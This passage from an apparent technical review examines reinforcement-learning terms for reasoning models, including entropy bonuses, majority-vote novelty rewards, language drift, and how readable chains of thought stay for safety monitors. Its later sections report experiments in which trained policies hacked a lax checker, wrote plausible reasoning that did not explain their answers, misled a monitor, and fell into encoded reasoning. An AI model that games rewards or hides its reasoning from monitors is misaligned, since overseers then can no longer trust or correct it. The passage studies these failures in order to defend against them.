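On mathematics, moderate entropy raised pass@64 by two to five points over GRPO, with about the same single-attempt accuracy. Raising entropy above about 0.2 nats brought no more gain. On the other tasks, pass@64 fell as entropy rose, and every method did worse than the untrained model. The extra variety therefore helped only on the kind of problem the model had trained on. Without an entropy bonus, making one update per batch instead of four raised GRPO's pass@64 on mathematics to 74.4%, about the same gain as the bonus gave.

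A constant entropy bonus can do harm, as it did in Xu and colleagues' runs. Cao and colleagues also saw entropy grow out of control with a plain bonus.

### Majority voting with a novelty reward

Majority-vote rewards lower entropy without using known answers. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, combined them with a reward for unusual reasoning, in a method called EVOL-RL:

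1. Sample a group of answers and find the most common final answer.
2. Convert each answer's reasoning into a vector and measure its similarity to the others. Novelty is 1 minus the average of two numbers, the mean similarity to answers on the same side of the vote and the highest similarity to any answer.
3. Rescale novelty to run from 0 to 1 on each side of the vote.
4. Give majority answers a reward between 0.5 and 1 and minority answers one between −1 and −0.5, with more for greater novelty. Answers in an invalid format get −1.

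Every majority answer therefore earns more than every minority answer, and novelty affects the ranking only within each group. The method also uses clip-higher and an entropy bonus. The table gives pass@1 and pass@16, in percent, for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on the 30 AIME 2024 problems without their answers.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 / 32.4 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 67.4 / 89.6 |
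| Majority vote | 16.7 / 16.7 | 4.6 / 18.5 | 73.8 / 84.5 |
| EVOL-RL | 20.6 / 40.9 | 17.1 / 42.0 | 79.6 / 93.6 |

Training with the majority vote alone left pass@1 and pass@16 equal on the training problems. The policy was apparently certain of one answer to each problem, and it was right on five of the 30. He et al. found majority voting stable on very small datasets, but a policy can keep its average accuracy during such training while losing most of its alternative answers. EVOL-RL improved both pass@1 and pass@16 on all three benchmarks.

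Zhou and colleagues explain the benefit with a simplified objective that adds $\lambda$ times the average dissimilarity between two samples to the reward for right answers. The reward alone is the same whether the policy uses one correct method or several, so even a small $\lambda$ makes using several better. Moving a little probability from right answers to wrong ones lowers the expected reward by that amount and raises the dissimilarity term by at most $2\lambda D$ times as much, where $D$ is the largest possible dissimilarity. If $\lambda$ is below $1/(2D)$, the move therefore always lowers the objective. An entropy bonus has no such safe range, because its optimum gives wrong answers some probability at any weight.

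The separate contribution of novelty is less certain. Removing it cut pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2% to 27.0% in training on MATH-500, but only from 40.9% to 35.6% in training on AIME 2024. In training on AIME 2024, removing only the entropy bonus left scores on every benchmark almost the same as before training, yet removing clip-higher as well gave better single-attempt accuracy. This suggests that the run without only the entropy bonus failed for some other reason.

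Pass@16 is also a poor measure on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test where EVOL-RL gained up to 15 points over majority voting. Random guessing among four options would score 25% with one attempt and 99% across 16 attempts.

Zhou and colleagues therefore looked at the answers themselves, measuring how often at least one sample was right when the majority was wrong. Between steps 40 and 105 of training on MATH-500, this rate fell from 45.1% to 38.3% with majority voting and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% with EVOL-RL. They also had a larger Qwen model compare pairs of correct solutions to AIME 2024 problems. The share of pairs that used different approaches rose from 11.1% before training to 22.2% after it, based on only 25 pairs before and 51 after.

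## Whether the terms keep reasoning readable

Before a reasoning model answers, it writes out its working in a chain of thought, which can be thousands of tokens long. Safety researchers want to read this text because it can reveal plans that don't appear in the answer. For example, a coding model might write that it will hard-code the expected test results, then submit a program that looks normal. Checking the chain of thought for such plans is called monitoring, and researchers usually have another language model do it.

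According to Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, monitoring works only if the chain of thought is legible enough for a reader to follow and faithful to how the model reached its answer. A reward for correct answers requires neither property. Such a reward is not enough to make the reasoning influence the answer or let a reader use it to check the answer, according to *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026).

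Auxiliary terms may have more influence over wording than over accuracy. Suppose a policy can write the same argument in plain English or in private shorthand, and both lead to the right answer equally often. The reward's average gradient on that choice is then zero, as it was for coin-flip rewards, so even a small auxiliary term can change the wording. A KL penalty would restore the reference model's mix of the two, an entropy bonus would push towards an even split, and a reward for likelihood under a fixed model would favour plain English. But if shorthand raises accuracy, the reward pushes towards it. An auxiliary term would then have to outweigh the reward to keep the reasoning readable, and the model would lose some accuracy.

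### How often reasoning becomes illegible

Jose tested 14 models on science questions from GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then returned to coherent text for the final answer. In one of R1's chemistry solutions, ordinary sentences gave way to phrases such as "sending guilty ethan Benzyne". Anthropic's Claude models were noticeably more legible. DeepSeek-V3, which R1 and R1-Zero were built on, almost never wrote such text, so reinforcement learning is the likely cause. Illegibility also increased with the difficulty of the question, so a monitor may be unable to follow the reasoning on hard questions, where it matters most.

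To test whether the models need this text, Jose cut QwQ's reasoning at the first clearly illegible passage and made the model answer from what came before. Accuracy fell by 53%, which Jose also describes as a 36% increase in wrong answers. The two figures agree if accuracy fell by 36 percentage points, from about 68% to 32%, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

The drop probably overstates the value of the illegible text, because the cut also removed any later reasoning that made sense. Cutting a legible chain of thought halfway through would presumably lower accuracy too. Another of Jose's tests, which avoids this problem, took 100 samples per question and found that the correlation between how legible QwQ's reasoning was and whether its answer was right averaged only 0.06. Jose concludes that models make some use of illegible text but that it works no better than ordinary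 language. If so, a term that favours readable wording should reduce accuracy only slightly.

Nonsense could also persist without being useful. GRPO gives every token in a right answer the same advantage, so a stray word gains probability along with the steps that mattered. Over many answers, these gains should cancel against losses in wrong answers, but a few chance appearances in right answers could make the word frequent. Later reasoning might then come to depend on it, because the model has rarely generated reasoning without it.

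Reasoning can be hard to follow even when it contains no nonsense. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how well the weaker models could finish the task. Across 84,000 chains of thought from 12 models, those from the best-performing and the most efficient models helped the weaker models least. An efficient model may leave out steps that a weaker reader needs, and a likelihood term would not specifically reward the model for including them.

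### A reward for staying in one language

DeepSeek added a readability term when it trained DeepSeek-R1, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese. The term is the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

DeepSeek added this language-consistency score directly to the rest of the reward. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a right answer with half its reasoning in another language totals 1.5, and a wrong answer with all its reasoning in the target language totals 1. A right answer therefore never scores below a wrong one, and the term mainly affects how equally correct answers rank against each other.

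*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the term slightly lowered performance, mostly in coding, but made the text more readable and closer to what people prefer. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that the finished model still mixed languages.

Other experiments give mixed results on whether enforcing language consistency lowers accuracy. In *Think Natively* (2025), removing a consistency reward from the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy, but the model then answered every question in English, regardless of the question's language. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a small model whose language consistency fell to zero when it was rewarded only for accuracy. Adding a consistency term restored consistency without reducing accuracy. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* found that restricting reasoning to Latin or Chinese script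 significantly improved results on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

These results are consistent if the effect on accuracy depends on the target language. Requiring a model to reason in a language it handles well may leave accuracy unchanged or even improve it, while requiring a weaker language lowers it. In that case, DeepSeek's small loss doesn't imply that every constraint on wording reduces accuracy.

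The language-consistency reward counts words without checking whether they make sense. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning that the evaluation group METR uncovered. It includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions". Every word is English, so the reward would give the fragment the highest score. It also would not detect words that change their meaning, as "punk" did in the 2019 translation game.

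### The case that drift is unavoidable

Sullivan and Koller argue that no constraint on language can avoid a cost in reward. They treat a model as a distribution over pairs of a chain of thought $z$ and an answer $y$, and compare it with $P$, the unknown distribution of what people would write for the same prompt $x$. Language drift is the average divergence from $P$ to the model:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(z, y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z, y \mid x)\big)\big]$$

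They prove three theorems about it:

- Rewarding only right answers permits unlimited drift. The proof takes the chain of thought that people would be least likely to write, follows it with the right answer, and moves the model's probability towards that pair. The reward never falls, but the probability of everything else shrinks towards zero, so drift grows without limit.
- Supervised training has a finite limit on drift. If each version of the model predicts a fixed distribution of worked examples at least as well as the previous version, it can't move arbitrarily far from those examples. The examples themselves are a fixed distance from human language.
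- Any limit on drift also limits reward. For every limit, there is a looser one that allows a higher expected reward.

The first theorem shows that the reward alone does nothing to keep reasoning readable, though Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that this doesn't prove drift will happen. They note that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model, and suggest that it drifts mainly when a task requires behaviour the starting model doesn't have.

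The second theorem gives a weak guarantee because its limit, though finite, can be enormous. The limit depends on the largest ratio between the probabilities that $P$ and the training examples' distribution assign to the same text. If the log probabilities differ by 0.1 nats per token over a 1,000-token text, the ratio is already about $10^{43}$. Supervised training may well keep language close to the examples in practice, but this bound is too loose to explain why.

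### What the third theorem establishes

The third theorem depends on the direction in which Sullivan and Koller measure divergence. They use KL from human language to the model, which grows whenever the model stops writing something that people write, including wrong answers. A model that always gives the one correct answer, in perfect English, gives every wrong answer zero probability, so its drift is infinite. The theorem therefore doesn't show that developers have to choose between readable reasoning and the best performance, although it seems to.

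Splitting the divergence into two parts makes this easier to see:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(z \mid x, y)\,\|\,\pi(z \mid x, y)\big)\Big]$$

The first part compares the answers, and the second compares the reasoning that accompanies each answer. Suppose the second part is zero, so that the model reasons exactly as people do when they reach the same answer. Suppose also that people are right 90% of the time and that the model gives wrong answers in the same proportions as people do. The table gives the drift at different levels of model accuracy.

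| Model's accuracy | Drift, nats |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.99% | 0.60 |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 |
| 100% | Infinite |

All five models write ordinary human reasoning. Limiting their drift to 1 nat would lower the best possible accuracy by about two in a million. The theorem is correct, but the accuracy loss it guarantees can be far too small to matter.

Sullivan and Koller concede that changes in the answers alone can produce the result, but they still count those changes as language drift. In their example, a model keeps people's usual reasoning on a problem that people usually get wrong and changes only the answer. It then writes a faulty argument followed by the right answer, and its words no longer mean what they used to.

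The model can also write the sound arguments that people produce only occasionally. If people solve a problem 1% of the time, a model that solves it 99% of the time in this way has a drift of 4.5 nats. Spread over a 1,000-token answer, that is less than 0.005 nats per token, and a person could follow every step. Problems whose solutions people would almost never write in any form are harder. A model may then need new concepts and new words for those concepts, but the theorem doesn't distinguish this from making fewer mistakes.

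The third theorem is false if one measures KL from the model to human language instead. A model that always reaches the right answer through human reasoning has a divergence of $-\ln h$, where $h$ is the share of people's answers that are right. That is 0.11 nats when people are right 90% of the time and 4.6 nats when they are right 1% of the time. A limit above $-\ln h$ does not reduce the reward the model can earn.

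The KL penalty in reinforcement learning uses this second direction, with the reference model in place of human language. It also gives a limit that the reward alone lacks. If training starts at the reference and never lowers the penalised objective, the penalty can't exceed the gain in reward, which is at most 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{1}{\beta}$$

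With the weights used in *DeepSeekMath* and *DeepSeek-R1*, this allowance is again 25 and 1,000 nats per answer, respectively. It starts over each time training replaces DeepSeek-R1's reference model.

A supervised loss on human-written reasoning, with weight $\gamma$, gives a limit in the same direction that Sullivan and Koller use. By the same argument, the cross-entropy on those examples can rise by at most $1/\gamma$, and the proof of their second theorem still holds with a slightly larger bound. Their first theorem therefore applies to a reward without auxiliary terms and gives little reason not to add one.

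Sullivan and Koller have not tested the third theorem in an experiment, though they plan to. They suggest it may explain DeepSeek's loss of performance, but it is equally compatible with the models that lost no performance or improved.

### Grade-school problems with and without worked examples

Sullivan and Koller's experiment compares drift under reinforcement learning and supervised training. They trained Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion on GSM8K, using five random seeds for each method. The reinforcement learning used DAPO, and the supervised training used the dataset's worked solutions. They then measured how easily other models could follow the reasoning:

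1. Sample a chain of thought and an answer for each test problem.
2. Cut the chain at ten points, from the very beginning to 90% of the way through.
3. Show each part to three small instruction-tuned models, without the problem, and ask them to guess the answer that the trained model went on to give.
4. Plot the share of correct guesses against the cut-off point, and compute the area between the curves for the two training methods.

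A negative difference in the table means that reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow than reasoning from supervised training. In the last row, the readers are other runs of the same model and training method.

| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, % | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning, % | 23 | 12 | 79 |
| Accuracy after supervised training, % | 32 | 24 | 63 |
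| Legibility difference, best versions | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility difference, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Difference when other runs are the readers | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |

Sullivan and Koller found that reinforcement learning made Llama's and Gemma's reasoning harder to follow, even when they compared versions with similar accuracy, but did not affect the readability of Qwen's. They attribute the difference to how much each model had to learn. Before training, Qwen often solved a problem correctly but then kept writing new problems, which hid its first answer. Counting first answers raises its accuracy before training by 41 points, so about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could solve very few problems at first and had to learn new behaviour.

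This explanation is plausible, but Qwen is the only model that already had the skill, and it also differs from the others in family and size. The effect may also be small. Sullivan and Koller expect almost no difference at the early cut-off points, and no single difference can exceed 1. If they are right, Qwen's area of 0.56 is possible only if each tenth of the chain counts as one whole step. On that scale, Llama's −0.24 is an average gap of less than 3 percentage points.

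Style could also explain some of the gap. The supervised models imitated short solutions that reach the result quickly, whereas the reinforcement-learning examples often restate the question first. One begins, "The shoes for John's 3 children are 2 pairs of shoes". The first half of such a text gives a reader less information, even though all of it is readable.

In other, more troubling examples, the trained models get the arithmetic right but mislabel the quantities. In a problem about the cost of grooming a dog after a 30% discount on $100, the trained Llama model wrote that the dog itself cost $100, but still reached the correct answer of $70. In another, Lily has 50 friends and Amy has 20 more, and the trained Gemma model gave "Lily's total friends" as 100 on its way to the correct joint total of 120. Each sentence is ordinary enough that a likelihood term would hardly penalize it.

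The experiment compares two training methods rather than different auxiliary terms. The search for good settings covered the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs, group size and sampling temperature, but not an entropy bonus or KL penalty. The results therefore don't show whether such a term would have kept Llama's and Gemma's reasoning closer to that of the supervised models.

### Varying the entropy bonus and the KL penalty

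Researchers in SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research, varied these terms directly in a project that began in autumn 2025. They used GRPO on Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. For the entropy bonus, they added 0.005 times the entropy, summed over the whole answer, to the reward. This bonus is fairly strong. If a right answer is worth 1, a 300-token answer with an average entropy of 0.3 nats per token would add 0.45, almost half as much.

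On GSM8K, several runs that combined this bonus with a sampling temperature of 1.5 produced more nonsense tokens as training went on, while accuracy stayed level or rose. When the researchers removed the bonus or lowered the temperature to 1.3, they saw little or no nonsense.

A large vocabulary can explain the seemingly abrupt effect of temperature. Sampling at temperature 1.5 divides the logits by 1.5, which raises the share of unlikely tokens. If one token has nearly all the probability and 100,000 unsuitable ones share 0.01% equally, the unsuitable tokens' combined share rises to about 9%.

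| Sampling temperature | Share of unsuitable tokens | Expected number in 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.01% | 0.02 |
| 1.3 | 1.2% | 2 |
| 1.5 | 9% | 18 |

At the highest temperature, sampling scatters random words through the policy's reasoning, and GRPO reinforces the attempts that still reach the right answer. The policy can learn either to sharpen its distribution, which removes the noise, or to ignore the noise. An entropy bonus penalises sharpening, so it favours learning to ignore the noise.

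The models seem to have ignored the nonsense. It appeared between passages of coherent reasoning, where a cap on average NLL could easily miss it, and the steps that led to the answer stayed readable. This is very different from a private code, although the researchers suggest that the models might start using the words in a longer run. Some of the words, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in runs with different random seeds, whereas Sullivan and Koller found signs that separate runs drift in different directions.

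A model can start writing nonsense without an entropy bonus. In a longer run on about 64,000 Big-Math problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained at temperature 1.5 with no bonus. It eventually wrote some nonsense even when sampled at temperature 1, though it often still answered correctly. The researchers don't know why the bonus mattered on GSM8K but not here. One possible reason is that a longer run gives random drift in wording more time to build up when the reward doesn't correct it.

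The researchers also tried KL weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, both positive and negative. A negative weight rewards the policy for moving away from the reference. Models trained with negative weights often solved the problem in clear language and then added hundreds of repeated punctuation marks or random characters.

Adding junk at the end is the easiest way for the policy to diverge from the reference, because it can't spoil reasoning that is already complete. If the policy becomes certain to write a token that has a surprisal of 12 nats under the reference, that token alone adds 12 nats of divergence. If the divergence counts in the reward, a weight of −0.05 turns this into a bonus of 0.6. The behaviour also depended on temperature. At a temperature of 0.3, models with a negative weight often stayed fully legible through two passes over GSM8K. At that temperature, a token with a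 probability of 1%, next to one with 99%, comes up less than once in four million draws, so the policy rarely samples the junk that would earn the reward.

Developers normally use positive weights, but we learn less from the runs that used them. The researchers describe no comparable nonsense in those runs. They report accuracy and whether the model could avoid the word "determine" when told to, but not readability scores for different positive weights. They also don't report the most useful test, which would add a positive KL penalty to the runs that combined the bonus with a temperature of 1.5.

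Their attempts to produce compressed reasoning mostly failed. They penalised answers for missing a target length, hoping the models would develop a dense but useful shorthand, but the models tended to guess instead. In one run that gradually tightened the target, accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, while the text remained generally legible. At least in small models, pressure to be brief seems to remove reasoning before it makes the language strange.

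### Rewarding shared information

A term can also target the link between reasoning and answer instead of the wording. In 2026, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, proposed rewarding the information that a chain of thought $Z$ and an output $O$ share, given the prompt $X$. By definition,

$$I(O; Z \mid X) = H(O \mid X) - H(O \mid X, Z)$$

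The term therefore rewards outputs that vary overall but are predictable once the reasoning is fixed. It combines an entropy bonus on the overall distribution of outputs with entropy minimisation on the distribution of outputs given the reasoning.

GRPO's groups provide a simple estimate. For answer $i$ in a group of 16,

$$\hat I_i = \log \pi(o_i \mid z_i, x) - \log \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} \pi(o_i \mid z_k, x)$$

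If an output has a probability of 90% after its own reasoning and 10% after each of the other 15 chains, the estimate is 1.79 nats. If it has a probability of 90% after every chain, the estimate is zero, because the choice of chain made no difference. So when a problem has only one right answer, a policy that always finds it gets no reward from the term, and could get more by varying its answers. Anwar and colleagues divide the estimate by the output's length, scale it and cap it, and the cap limits that incentive.

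They tested the term in settings where the policy could cheat. On difficult mathematics problems, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer, and another language model monitored the reasoning for signs of cheating. With the task reward alone, the policy learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then submit a negative number. In an example from a run that also rewarded the policy for passing the monitor, the reasoning was legible and arrived at 1/2, but it did not explain the submitted answer of −50.

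Rewarding the policy for passing the monitor made this deception worse. Adding the shared-information term to both rewards kept the monitor accurate, and cheating never became established. In a programming task, the policy gradually stopped cheating. When translating theorems into a formal language, it cheated much less but didn't stop.

Anwar and colleagues also used the shared-information term to repair a model after training. They first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reason more briefly, then trained it on the term with a penalty of weight $\beta$ for changing its output distribution. Another model rated legibility and coverage from 0 to 1, where coverage measures whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reproduce the answer.

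| Training | Legibility | Coverage | Median length, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.89 | 886 |
| Shared information only | 0.98 | 0.92 | 950 |
| Shorter reasoning | 0.96 | 0.74 | 256 |
| Shorter reasoning, then shared information, β = 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 341 |
| Shorter reasoning, then shared information, β = 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 598 |

The term restored most of the missing steps without lowering accuracy, but it also reversed much of the reduction in length. The experiment is good evidence that the term makes reasoning more complete. Legibility hardly changed in any of these runs because it was high from the start, so there is very little evidence that the term would fix the nonsense Jose found.

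Rewarding informative reasoning may not keep it readable, because the policy itself estimates how informative the reasoning is. A code that only the policy can read therefore counts as much as plain English. Rewarding the likelihood of a reference answer has the same weakness.

Anwar and colleagues saw signs of this in a task with simple equations. They rewarded a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for solving the equation while making the monitor predict a wrong answer, and added the shared-information term. In one of five runs, the policy stopped misleading the monitor and wrote out its steps clearly. In three runs, it left out some steps or included mistakes that it ignored. The remaining run produced heavily encoded reasoning and had by far the highest estimate of shared information, but the model could no longer solve the task reliably. The monitor in that run was instructed to tolerate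 missing steps, which made leaving them out less effective.

Anwar and colleagues suggest using another model's probabilities to compute the shared information, so that reasoning earns the reward only if an outside reader can use it. This would turn the legibility that Sullivan and Koller measured into a training signal, but it would also give the policy a fixed reader to exploit. Anwar and colleagues expect this version to be harder to estimate and optimise, so they leave it for later work.
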